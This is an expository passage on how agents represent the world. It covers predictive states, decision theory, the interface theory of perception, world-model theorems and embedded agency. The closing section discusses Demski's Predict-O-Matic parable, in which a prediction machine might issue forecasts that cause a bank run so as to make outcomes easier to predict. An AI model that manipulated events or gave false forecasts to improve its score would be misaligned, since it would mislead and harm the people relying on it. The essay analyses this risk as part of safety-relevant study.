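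The number of core tests can fall much further if we allow rules other than weighted sums. Singh and colleagues describe a ring of k switches. The agent sees only one switch, and can flip it or turn the ring one place in either direction. A hidden-state model needs 2ᵏ states and the weighted-sum rule needs 2ᵏ core tests, but a more complicated rule needs only k + 1 tests, which for ten switches is 11 instead of 1,024.

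### What the predictions leave out

Nothing in the robot's predictive state stands for the toy. If a machine sometimes pushed a rubber pad up to P instead, with the same probabilities, the table would be the same. Singh and colleagues seem to accept this, since they regard the table as the system itself, not a model of it. On this view, the system differs only if some test could reveal the difference.

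Something that doesn't affect an agent's observations can still affect its success. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, describe an agent in a corridor of five cells. It gets a reward for picking up a load at one end and another for dropping it at the other. There are ten hidden states, because the agent can be in each cell with or without a load. But the load doesn't affect what the agent will observe, so five core tests are enough to predict its observations.

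Suppose this agent is in the middle of the corridor. If it came from the loading end, it has a load and should go on to the unloading end, and if it came from the unloading end, it should go on to the loading end. Its predictions about what it will observe are the same in both cases, so it can't choose the right direction from its predictive state, although it could have from its history. Baisero and Amato solve this by adding predictions about rewards to the state, even though the agent doesn't observe the rewards. A teleosemantic theorist would expect a successful agent to represent whether it has a load, because its task depends on that. An agent whose only task was to predict its observations would have no use for that information.

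The table also leaves out the robot. The robot's actions enter as inputs from outside, so it is still separate from its environment in the way that *Embedded Agency* criticizes.

### Predictive states in trained systems

Neural networks seem to develop something like predictive states without anyone designing them to. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks to predict the next symbol in random sequences. Each history has a short list of numbers that determines the probability of every possible future, just as predictions for core tests do. They could calculate this list from a trained network's activations using one fixed linear formula, and the fit was much worse for untrained networks. This worked even for a process that no finite hidden-state model can generate. As with the probes on language models,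 however, reading the list from the activations doesn't show that the network uses it.

*Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) reports that training to predict only sometimes produces a representation of an environment's underlying structure, and that predicting further ahead can help.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks when an agent has to have predictive states. Suppose we ask an agent to bet on whether the robot's next reach will produce a touch. The chance is 75% if the robot has only waited once. It is 25% if the robot has reached, felt nothing and then waited once. An agent whose memory didn't distinguish between these histories would have to bet in the same way after both. If both were equally common, it would win half its bets, whereas the best possible agent would win 75%. Nayebi measures this shortfall as

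δ = 1 − V/V*

where V is the agent's chance of winning and V* is the best possible chance. Here δ is 1 − 0.5/0.75, or one third. Any agent that does better than this on average must have a memory that distinguishes between the two histories.

The argument applies only to differences that affect the bets. Nayebi points out that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between states that its goals never test. So an agent could win as often as possible without representing the toy's color, or whether it is a toy.

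Other researchers use predictive states to find out what a system needs to remember. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) studies programs that predict how a computer screen will change. If you copy a word, the screen may look the same as before, but pasting will produce a different result. The method therefore puts two histories in the same state only if they lead to the same current screen and the same predictions for the next screen after each action. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects predictive states with affordances, the possibilities for action that a situation offers. This connection brings predictive states close to Bickhard's indications.

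### Savage's states and outcomes

An agent that can predict what would follow each action still has to choose one. The statistician Leonard Savage published the standard theory of choice under uncertainty in 1954. In his best-known example, you have broken five good eggs into a bowl to make an omelet, and you have a sixth egg that may be rotten.

| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
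|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelet and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet and a wasted egg | Five-egg omelet |

In a decision table, the columns are states, the rows are acts, and the entries are outcomes. Savage defines an act as a function from states to outcomes. He proves that if your preferences between acts satisfy certain axioms, you choose as if you gave each state a probability and each outcome a utility, and preferred the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of the states. Philosophers and economists call this kind of result a representation theorem.

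Savage's theorem derives probabilities and utilities, but it takes the states and outcomes as given. It also requires you to have preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including one that gives you a six-egg omelet only if the sixth egg is rotten.

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) argue in *Constructive Decision Theory* that real choices don't come with a list of states. Savage defined a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, but someone deciding whether to buy shares in IBM may not know what is relevant. Blume and colleagues note that in Savage's own discussion, people construct the states as they think about the decision. Later theorists usually treated the states as given in the decision problem.

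### Choices as programs

Blume and colleagues start with a set of simple choices, such as using the egg or throwing it away, and a set of yes/no questions, such as whether the egg smells bad. They call these questions tests, although answering one needn't involve an experiment. People can combine choices and questions into programs of the form "if t then a else b", where a and b can also be programs. With one question and two simple choices, there are four distinct programs. Suppose you rank them in this order:

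1. If the egg smells bad, throw it away; otherwise use it.
2. Use it.
3. Throw it away.
4. If the egg smells bad, use it; otherwise throw it away.

The main axiom is cancellation. Programs 1 and 2 differ only when the egg smells bad, so your ranking implies that you would rather throw away a bad-smelling egg than use it. Programs 3 and 4 also differ only in that case, so you can't consistently prefer program 4 to program 3. In general, suppose two lists of programs have the same length and, for every way of answering the questions, lead to the same simple choices the same number of times. Then you can't prefer each program in the first list to the matching program in the second. We can find violations from your choices alone, without knowing what states you have in mind.

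Blume and colleagues prove that your ranking satisfies their version of this axiom if and only if we can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities that make it a ranking by expected utility. If your ranking is complete, the states can be the possible combinations of answers. With n questions there are up to 2ⁿ states. The egg example has one question, so it needs two states, one for each answer.

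Incomplete rankings need more states than there are combinations of answers to the person's questions. Suppose someone has no questions and can't decide between two jobs. There is then only one combination of answers, but the theorem needs at least two states, which we can think of as the two ways she might make up her mind. Part of a constructed state can therefore be about the person and not the world outside her. She can rule out states by learning the answer to a question or by settling one of her own preferences.

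### Two descriptions of the same treatment

Because programs are made of sentences, the theory allows someone to value one option differently under two descriptions. Blume and colleagues discuss an experiment from 1982 in which people chose between two treatments for lung cancer. Some of them read these figures for every 100 patients:

| | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Survive the treatment | 90 | 100 |
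| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Others read how many patients had died at each stage, which for surgery was 10, 32 and 66. The two descriptions are equivalent, but 18% of people preferred radiation after reading about survival and 44% after reading about deaths.

Suppose surgery is described either as "34 patients are alive after five years" or as "66 patients are dead after five years". If we treat surgery as one of Savage's acts, with the same outcomes under both descriptions, the description shouldn't matter. On the constructive theory, the descriptions are different sentences, and each person has a theory of the world, a set of statements she treats as certain. If her theory says that such pairs of sentences are equivalent, cancellation requires her to be indifferent between programs that differ only in which description they use. Otherwise the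 constructed states can include one in which the first sentence is true and the second is false. She can then value surgery differently under the two descriptions and still maximize expected utility.

Most people would surely agree, if asked, that 34 survivors out of 100 means 66 deaths. Blume and colleagues could answer that people don't always think of this when they choose, and they extend their theory to people who miss logical equivalences. But if we ignore what people say when asked, we have to infer which equivalences they recognize from the same choices we were trying to explain. The theory shows that these choices are compatible with expected utility, but it doesn't predict which descriptions will change what people choose.

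### What the constructed states are about

The ranking of the four egg programs doesn't determine how likely you think a bad smell is. We can represent the same ranking in two ways:

| | First representation | Second representation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the egg smells bad | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Utility of throwing away a bad-smelling egg | 2 | 5 |
| Utility of using an egg that smells fine | 4 | 2.5 |
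| Utility of the other two outcomes | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, the four programs have expected utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Someone who smells many eggs could find that one probability is more accurate, but your choices don't show that you believe either of them. Blume and colleagues accept that their representation makes sense as an account of beliefs and desires only if something outside the theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

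If you are indifferent between a bet that pays $100 if the egg smells bad and a lottery ticket with a 20% chance of paying $100, we can conclude that your probability that the egg smells bad is 20%. This works only if $100 is worth the same to you whether or not the egg smells bad. Blume and colleagues make a similar assumption when they take outcomes as given. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) instead uses the same descriptions for states and outcomes, so that a program leads from one described state to another.

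Constructed states can also draw distinctions that the person couldn't put into words. Suppose an investor prefers $50,000 to 100 shares in Google, and prefers the shares to nothing. If the only outcomes are $50,000 and nothing, we need one state in which the shares bring her $50,000 and another in which they bring her nothing. We might call these the states in which Google is a good or a bad investment, but Blume and colleagues point out that she may have no words for this. A second investor who does ask whether Google is a good investment could have exactly the same representation, so we can't tell from the representation which of them is thinking about Google's prospects.

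The robot's predictive state is easier to interpret because it is about what the robot would feel after certain actions. The theory evaluates this state only as a prediction. After waiting once, the robot predicts a touch with 75% probability. This prediction is correct even if the toy is on the shelf, because 75% is the right probability given the robot's history. The state would be wrong if the toy moved half the time but the robot's weights implied that it moved a quarter of the time.

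Adding a function allows for a further kind of error. Suppose engineers trained the robot to fetch toys, and its predictions helped it do this because touches at P came from toys. On Shea's theory, its state could then represent a toy as being at P. If someone replaced the toy with a rubber pad that moved in the same way, every prediction about touch would still be correct, but the robot would be wrong about the toy. Its predictive state is the same in both cases, so its training would explain the error.

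Constructive decision theory needs a similar addition, because it assumes that the person's sentences already mean something. If we replaced "egg" with "mushroom" throughout her programs and kept the same ranking, the theorem would still hold. This matters in the cancer experiment. If exactly 34 of 100 patients are alive, the other 66 must be dead, so anyone who gives positive probability to a state where the first is true and the second is false has made a mistake. Blume and colleagues suggest using such probabilities to measure how far a description has misled someone. But we can recognize the mistake only because we know what "alive" and "dead" mean, which we can't learn from her ranking alone.

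## Whether useful representations are also accurate

In most of the theories so far, what a state means depends partly on how an agent uses it. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks that, at least in perception, we should not expect the most useful states to be accurate too. One reason to expect accuracy is that a map with the streets in the right places gets more people home.

### Perception as an interface

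*The interface theory of perception*, by Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, argues that evolution has given us perceptions that guide useful behavior without showing us what the world is like. Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder may be stored far apart on the disk, and the folder is easy to use partly because it hides this. Hoffman thinks that even space and time may belong to the interface and not to the world behind it.

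For example, suppose an animal has to choose between two sites, each with 1 to 4 units of some resource, and all four amounts are equally likely. As with salt or water, too much is as bad as too little. The animal can tell only two kinds of site apart, and the table shows two ways it might sort sites into those kinds.

| | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units | 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
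| First perceiver sees | few | few | many | many |
| Second perceiver sees | bad | good | good | bad |

The first perceiver earns 5 on average, because "few" sites and "many" sites are both worth 5 on average. The second finds at least one good site in three out of four choices, so it earns 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 on average.

Hoffman and his colleagues call the first perceiver's categories veridical, or truthful, because they preserve the order of the amounts, with every "few" site having less than every "many" site. In *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, Hoffman, Singh and Mark describe evolutionary simulations in which strategies tuned to payoffs can drive veridical ones to extinction.

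But the second perceiver has only lost information about the amount; it isn't wrong about it. On Millikan's theory, its state "good" would mean something like *this site has a suitable amount*, which is true whenever the state occurs. Hoffman rejects this defense of accuracy. In a reply published in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), he writes that perceptions don't accurately represent fitness either, and only have to lead to greater fitness than a competitor's. A teleosemantic theorist would want to know what content these perceptions have that could make them inaccurate.

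The example also depends on the limit of two categories, since an animal that saw the exact amounts would also earn 7.5. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding distinctions to the ones an animal already has can never lower its best possible payoff, provided that nothing is subtracted from the payoff for making them.

An animal can do worse with more information if less of it is relevant to the task. Suppose fruits are ripe or unripe and large or small, with all four combinations equally common, and an animal wants to pick out the ripe ones. If it sees only ripeness, it gets 1 bit of information about each fruit and is always right. If it can tell whether large fruits are ripe but can't tell small fruits apart, it gets 1.5 bits on average but is right only 75% of the time.

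Brains use energy to represent real distinctions. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) counts both errors and the resources used in processing against an organism's fitness. It predicts that organisms will stall at a threshold between low-fidelity and high-fidelity perception when their environment becomes more complex faster than their brains become more efficient.

### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

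Prakash, Stephens and colleagues tried to prove a more general claim in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, drafted in 2017 and later published in a journal. They compare two strategies that receive the same sensory signals. The Truth strategy works out the most probable cause of each signal and picks the signal whose most probable cause is worth the most. The Fitness-only strategy averages the value of all possible causes of each signal, weighted by probability, and picks the signal with the highest average.

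In their example, an animal has to choose between two signals from food, which we can think of as smells. There are three kinds of food, and we can convert the probabilities into 28 typical encounters:

| | Value | Encounters with smell 1 | Encounters with smell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food A | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Food B | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Food C | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Average value | | 5 | 6.6 |

The Truth strategy takes smell 1 to be food B and smell 2 to be food C. It chooses smell 1, because B is worth 4 and C is worth 3, and earns 5 on average. The Fitness-only strategy accounts for the 20% chance that smell 2 comes from the very valuable food A, so it chooses smell 2 and earns 6.6 on average.

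The theorem assumes that the animal knows how probable each state of the world is, how the states produce signals, and what each state is worth. According to the 2017 draft, if we choose the values and the prior probabilities at random, the chance that Fitness-only will drive Truth to extinction is at least

(n − 3) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of possible signals. This is one third for 4 signals and 98% for 100.

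In the proof, Fitness-only by definition picks the signal with the highest average value, so Truth can match it only by picking the same signal. The draft then counts the possible pairs of signals and concludes that the two strategies will rarely pick the same one when there are many signals. This count treats the two choices as unrelated, which isn't always reasonable. For example, if each signal had only one possible cause, the strategies would always agree.

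A more serious problem is that the theorem doesn't compare accurate perceptions with inaccurate ones. Both strategies receive the same signals, and Truth loses because it ignores every cause except the most probable one. Fitness-only uses the probability of each food given each smell, which is accurate information about the food. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) therefore asks whether the winning animal needs accurate information or could use a shortcut. An inherited preference for smell 2 would earn the same 6.6 without any information about which foods cause that smell.

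The shortcut fails if the values change. Suppose food B ripens and is now worth 12. The average value of smell 1 rises to 10.5 and that of smell 2 to 8.2, so the animal should switch to smell 1. It can work this out if it has kept the probabilities, but not if it has inherited only a preference for smell 2. Prakash and colleagues say that their theorem also covers changing payoffs, because both strategies face the same payoffs at any given moment. But the theorem covers them only because they allow Fitness-only to calculate new averages, which it can't do without the probabilities.

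### When one perceiver has many goals

The same thing happens to the two perceivers at the resource sites if the payoffs change so that more of the resource is better, with the four amounts worth 0, 3, 6 and 9. A "many" site is now worth 7.5 on average and a "few" site 1.5. The first perceiver finds a "many" site in three choices out of four, so it earns 0.75 × 7.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 6 on average. The second earns 4.5, because its "good" and "bad" sites are both worth 4.5 on average.

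An animal might face both sets of payoffs, perhaps because it needs the resource for two purposes. If the two sets are equally common, the first perceiver earns 5.5 on average and the second earns 6. The first does better only if the new payoffs apply more than 62.5% of the time. So a second goal can favor accuracy, but doesn't always. An animal that saw the exact amounts would do best, earning 7.5 under the old payoffs and about 6.4 under the new ones.

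Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, tested what happens with more goals. Each simulated agent saw 11 amounts of a resource in two colors. It knew which payoffs applied in each round and could choose the better color accordingly, but it couldn't change which amounts looked red and which looked green. Agents that earned more had more offspring, with occasional mutations in their colors. After 1,500 generations, the researchers checked whether the most common way of coloring the amounts preserved their order:

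| Number of payoff functions | Simulations in which order-preserving colors won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

About 99% of the starting strategies didn't preserve the order, which makes these results more impressive. In further simulations with just two payoff functions, order-preserving colors won 91% of the time when the functions overlapped by about half, and every time when they overlapped by about a tenth. However, two functions with so little overlap probably peak near opposite ends of the scale. A single function that peaks near one end can also favor order-preserving colors, so conflict between the goals may not explain the whole effect.

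The argument also assumes that perception stays the same when goals change. Otherwise an animal could see sites as good or bad for one purpose and as few or many for another. Berke and colleagues point out that the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal. They accept that psychologists disagree about how much goals affect perception, and make their conclusion conditional on perception being inflexible.

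Berke and colleagues conclude that humans see the world as it is, which goes further than their simulations support. In the condition with 2,000 payoff functions, most of the final agents had divided the 11 amounts into a group of five and a group of six. Their colors preserved the order of the amounts but showed little else about them. Order was also useful only because neighboring amounts had similar payoffs. If payoffs had varied randomly from one amount to the next, Berke and colleagues would expect no kind of coloring to outperform the others.

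*Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (Martínez 2019) presents a family of counterexamples to Hoffman's argument. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues connect this work with information that is useful only when an animal combines several signals. Suppose a frog's eggs hatch only in salty pools when the water is cold, and only in fresh pools when it is warm. If all four kinds of pool are equally common, neither saltiness nor temperature alone helps the frog predict whether its eggs will hatch. The frog's sense of salt can't usefully sort pools into good and bad, but it can indicate how salty they are, and the frog can combine this with the temperature. A change in temperature then has the same effect as a change of goal, because it changes whether salty or fresh pools are better for the eggs.

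### The good regulator theorem

Other researchers start with a successful agent and ask what it must contain. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, where a regulator is anything that responds to a system to keep some outcome steady. People often cite the paper to argue that anything that controls its surroundings well must represent them.

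The theorem proves much less than this. Richens and Everitt (2024) explain in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, strictly, it proves only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, meaning that it always gives the same response to the same state. Conant and Ashby counted this function as a model of the system. But suppose the best way to keep a cellar at a steady temperature is to leave the door shut in all weather. The rule "keep the door shut" is a deterministic function of the weather, so it would count as a model of the weather, although it contains no information about the weather.

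John Wentworth proposed a repair in 2021, in which the regulator has to store what it has learned about the system before it finds out which of many goals it will have. Suppose the animal in the food example smells a food, later learns what each kind is worth that day, and then must choose between this food and a sure reward of some size. If the values never changed, it could store just the average value of food with that smell. To choose well whatever the values turn out to be, it has to store enough to recover the probability of each kind of food. The regulator now needs accurate information about the system because its goals vary, much as in the simulations by Berke and colleagues.

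### Recovering a causal model from decisions

Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result about agents that cope with changes in their environment. We can illustrate the method with a doctor who should prescribe a drug only if more than half of the patients on a ward are infected. We tell her that someone has deliberately infected a certain share of the patients, chosen at random, and we raise this share until she starts to prescribe. If she starts at 37.5%, and she is right to, we can infer without asking her that 20% of the other patients are infected, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

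Similar questions can reveal what causes what. Suppose we tell her that a pill has removed every patient's fever. If infection causes fever, this shouldn't change how many patients she treats as infected, but it should if fever caused infection.

The theorem generalizes this to all the variables that affect how well a decision turns out. It assumes that

- the agent makes good decisions under every change of a certain kind, such as fixing or shifting the value of one variable, and under random mixtures of these changes
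- the agent knows which change has occurred
- the best decision depends on the state of the environment
- the decision doesn't itself affect the parts of the environment that matter to the outcome.

For almost all environments that meet these conditions, we can work out the causal relations and their probabilities from an optimal agent's decisions. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the model are also small, though we may miss some weak causes. Richens and Everitt say the last assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, and they expect they could drop it.

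The first assumption is very demanding, because no real doctor copes with every possible change. But the authors think an agent that handles fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model.

### Recovering a world model from goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. They define a world model as an approximation of the probability that each action will lead from one state of the environment to another. Usage varies, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term now covers systems ranging from simulators to video generators.

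The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. It must be able to pursue goals that consist of up to n steps in sequence, as well as goals that let it choose between two such sequences.

Suppose pressing a button sometimes opens a door. We let the agent choose between two goals for the next 100 presses, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. A good agent will choose "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high. If it switches at around k = 40, the door must open about 40% of the time. We can therefore infer what the agent has learned about probabilities from its choices, as in the bets Nayebi considers.

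Let P be the true probability of some result of an action, and let δ be the largest share by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible chance. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the agent can handle goals of 101 steps at least half as well as the best possible agent, and the door opens half the time, the probability estimated from the agent's choices is off by at most 0.1. So even an agent that often fails must have learned a fairly accurate model if its goals are long enough. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If the door opens only 1% of the time, an estimate from the same agent's choices could be anywhere from 0 to about 3%.

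The theorem requires the agent to do well on every goal of this kind, although the proof uses only a small set of them. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that failed completely at some goals, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The researchers could still recover a good model from these agents, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The proof applies only when the agent can observe the whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses this restriction.

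Richens and colleagues prove, however, that an agent that cares only about the next step can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. For instance, if one button opens the door more often than another, the agent needs to know only which button is better.

Savage's theorem, by contrast, assumes only that an agent's preferences are consistent, so the probabilities it derives from them can be completely wrong about the world. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds, and an agent can't reliably succeed at so many goals if its choices fit the wrong probabilities.

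But success alone doesn't show that the agent represents these probabilities. The theorem shows that we could calculate them from its choices, but the paper notes that this doesn't show how the agent uses them, or whether it uses them to plan. As with probes on language models, we would still need evidence that this information helps explain the agent's success.

### Whether most purposes need accuracy

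Many people find it plausible that accurate beliefs help you whatever you want, which would make accuracy a subgoal of most purposes. This claim would help Demski's theory of meaning more than most theories, because it would explain why so many agents have states that some process has optimized to be accurate.

Hoffman's simulations are a good reason to reject the simplest version of the claim that useful representations are accurate. When too little and too much of a resource are both useless, an animal gains nothing from knowing which of the two a site has. Accuracy serves a purpose only when it concerns things that affect that purpose. The original good regulator theorem doesn't support the claim, because a regulator with no information at all satisfies the theorem.

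The simulations by Berke and colleagues, Wentworth's repair and the 2025 theorem all support the claim that an agent with many purposes needs accuracy. This doesn't imply that most individual purposes need it. For example, a person needs a detailed map to be ready to go anywhere in a city, but can walk to work with only a list of turns.

The 2024 theorem comes closer to the original claim because it involves only one purpose. Richens and Everitt show that an agent needs a causal model to achieve almost any purpose under enough changes. For example, the list of turns is no longer enough to get you to work if your street might be closed or your office might move. The causal model needs to include only what affects the agent's purpose, so a doctor and a sailor would need different models, which would overlap where the same causes matter to both.

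Even then, the theorems are only about what a successful agent has learned. They don't establish that accuracy is a subgoal, meaning something the agent pursues or that selection or training at least favors. But if training rewards success in changing conditions, it will tend to favor accurate states as a means to success. On most teleosemantic theories, those states would then have the function of being accurate, whether or not the agent ever tries to be accurate.

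All of these results also assume that an agent's beliefs affect its success only through its choices. But a nervous speaker might give a better talk because she overrates her own talent.

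## Representing a world that contains the representer

The nervous speaker's confidence about the talk affects how it goes. Beliefs can affect the things they are about because they are part of the world. Embedded agents are also part of the world, which creates two further difficulties. They are smaller than the world they represent, and a complete account of that world would have to describe them too.

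### More states than records

Suppose a world consists of ten switches, and three of them make up an agent's memory. The world can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and the memory can hold 2³ = 8 different records, so each record covers 128 states on average. More generally, a world of N switches has 2ᴺ possible states, and a memory of M switches can hold 2ᴹ records. Whenever M is smaller than N, at least two states of the world must share a record, and the agent can't tell them apart.

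Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result covers classical and quantum systems, whether or not their laws involve chance. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that an observer cannot distinguish two states of the whole system if the observer's own state is the same in both. For example, if you flip a switch outside the observer's memory without changing the memory, the record stays the same. This argument doesn't rely on counting states, so it also works for a world with infinitely many of them.

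Neither argument identifies a particular fact that the agent can't represent. The agent can use its three bits to record the states of any three of the other seven switches, but not all seven at once.

An embedded agent may be unable to check its own records. According to *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, an observer can't establish whether its observation was perfect. A second observer could check the first, but then someone would have to check the second. Svozil (2016) adds that measurements in quantum physics involve exchanging discrete packets of energy, which limits how well any system can inspect itself.

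These limits concern what an agent can tell apart, but we also need to distinguish a coarse record from a wrong one. Suppose a sensor normally turns on one bit of an agent's memory when the room is warm. The bit doesn't distinguish the countless ways the air in a warm room can be arranged, but this only makes it coarse. If sunlight falls on the sensor in a cold room, the bit also comes on, and it seems to be wrong.

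A theory avoids Fodor's disjunction problem only if it makes the bit's content a smaller set of states than those in which the bit comes on. For Millikan, this set contains the states that explain why responding to the bit was useful. For Bickhard, it contains the states in which the interactions the bit indicates would succeed.

### A description without a nest of copies

If you paint a picture of your studio that includes the picture itself, the canvas has to show a smaller canvas, which has to show a smaller one still, and so on. An agent that stored a complete picture of a world containing itself would have the same problem. But a description can also take the form of a recipe. Try following this instruction:

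> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

You get an exact copy of the whole instruction. This works because you use the quoted words twice, first as plain text and then as a quotation, so the instruction only needs to contain a copy of its first half.

A quine is a program that prints its own text. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant use the technique behind quines to let an agent's program and the program of its universe refer to each other. The agent can then prove things about a universe that contains it, without storing an endless series of copies.

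This is compatible with Breuer's theorem because the recipe provides only the program's text, which stays the same as the program runs, while the contents of its memory change. The recipe also doesn't provide a prediction of what the program will do next. To make one, the program might have to simulate itself, including its own simulation.

### Agents that read their own predictions

Suppose a machine shows Bob a prediction of whether he will turn left or right, and he always does the opposite. The prediction will be wrong even if the machine has a perfect copy of Bob's brain and unlimited time to analyze it. The machine may be able to compute exactly how Bob will respond to each prediction, and it could write the correct answer on paper and lock it in a drawer, but it can't show Bob a correct prediction.

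An agent can have this problem with its own predictions. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses a man who enjoys acting against predictions, including his own. If he predicts what he will do, he either gets it wrong or acts against his preferences.

Agents without this taste can also get into trouble by reasoning about themselves. In the five-and-ten problem from *Embedded Agency*, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof of this sentence:

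*If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing.*

If it finds a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The sentence looks false, but an agent that searches for long enough will prove it:

1. Suppose the sentence has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of the sentence is then true. So is the second half, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
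3. The agent can work through steps 1 and 2 itself, so it can prove that the sentence is true if it has a proof.
4. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, if you can prove that a sentence is true if it has a proof, you can prove the sentence. The agent therefore proves it and takes the $5.

Because the agent believes it would get nothing for taking the $10, it never takes it and never finds out otherwise. Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own actions doesn't necessarily help. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to end badly, because it would have to be insane to do so, so it always turns left. It might discover its mistake if we made it try each action occasionally.

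### Forecasts that change the odds

A forecast can also change an event's probability without making the event certain or impossible. Suppose the probability of an event becomes f(p) once someone forecasts it with probability p. The forecast is consistent if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. The table gives three examples with invented figures.

| Event | Probability after a forecast of p | Consistent forecasts |
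|---|---|---|
| A speaker's talk goes well | 0.2 + 0.6p | 0.5 |
| A bank fails | 0.1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Nineveh falls | 0.9 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0.1 | None |

In the first example, p is the speaker's confidence that she will succeed. If she is 90% confident, her chance of success is 74%, so she is overconfident, but she is more likely to succeed than if she were 50% confident. Her confidence matches her chance of success only when she is 50% confident.

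In the second example, customers rush to withdraw their money if the published probability that the bank will fail is at least 50%. Forecasts of 90% and 10% are both right, because the first causes a run on the bank and the second doesn't.

Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, illustrates self-negating prophecies with the biblical story behind the third example. Jonah predicts that the wicked city of Nineveh will be destroyed, its people repent, and the city survives. With the figures in the table, if the forecast chance of destruction is below 50%, the people stay wicked and the city will probably fall, while a higher forecast will probably save it.

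Nineveh has no consistent forecast because f(p), the probability of destruction given a forecast of p, jumps when p reaches 0.5. If f has no jumps, it must have a fixed point, which is a consistent forecast. This is because f(p) is at least p when p is 0 and at most p when p is 1, so it must equal p for some p from 0 to 1. For example, if the people of Nineveh repented gradually as the forecast got worse, so that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, a forecast of 50% would be consistent.

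*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes how a predictor could move towards a fixed point without looking for one. Suppose the speaker starts with no confidence, and after many talks she adjusts it to match how often she has succeeded. Her confidence rises from 0% to 20%, then to 32% and 39.2%, and approaches 50%.

The same could happen inside a predictor that simulates a world containing a predictor, which simulates another such world, until the innermost simulation crashes. If we work outwards from the crash, each prediction affects the world one level out, just as the speaker's confidence affects her next talks. In the Nineveh example, the forecasts would instead alternate between 90% and 10% forever.

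In machine learning, researchers call predictions that influence their own outcomes performative. They distinguish a consistent prediction from one that gets the best score once we count its influence. Suppose a coach forecasts how likely the talk is to go well, and the speaker believes him. We measure his error by counting a good talk as 1 and a bad talk as 0, and squaring the difference between this number and his forecast:

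| Coach's forecast | Chance that the talk goes well | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The coach's only consistent forecast has the largest average error of any forecast he could make. If he wanted the best score, he would tell the speaker that she was certain to fail or certain to succeed, although neither would be true.

### The Predict-O-Matic

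Demski explores these problems in the 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. The Predict-O-Matic is a machine that learns to predict anything people ask about, and the characters disagree about whether it will manipulate the world. Demski doesn't fully endorse any of their views.

An intern argues that the machine will have to choose between several self-fulfilling predictions. In the bank example, forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same average squared error, 0.09, so the machine can't choose between them on accuracy alone. But if the bank had a 20% chance of failing without a run, a forecast of 20% would have an average squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 90%. A machine that chose the forecast with the lowest error would cause a run on the bank, because a run would make the bank's future easier to predict.

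A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its predictions to be more like what happened, rather than choosing in this way. With the original figures, a machine that starts at a forecast of 40% will tend to move towards 10%, and one that starts at 60% towards 90%.

In the Nineveh example, a machine that made small adjustments to its forecast would stay near 50%. The probability of destruction would be 90% whenever the forecast was slightly below 50%, and 10% whenever it was at or slightly above 50%. If people kept rebuilding the city, it would be destroyed about half the time in the long run, so the machine would seem accurate on average even though each forecast was far from the true probability.

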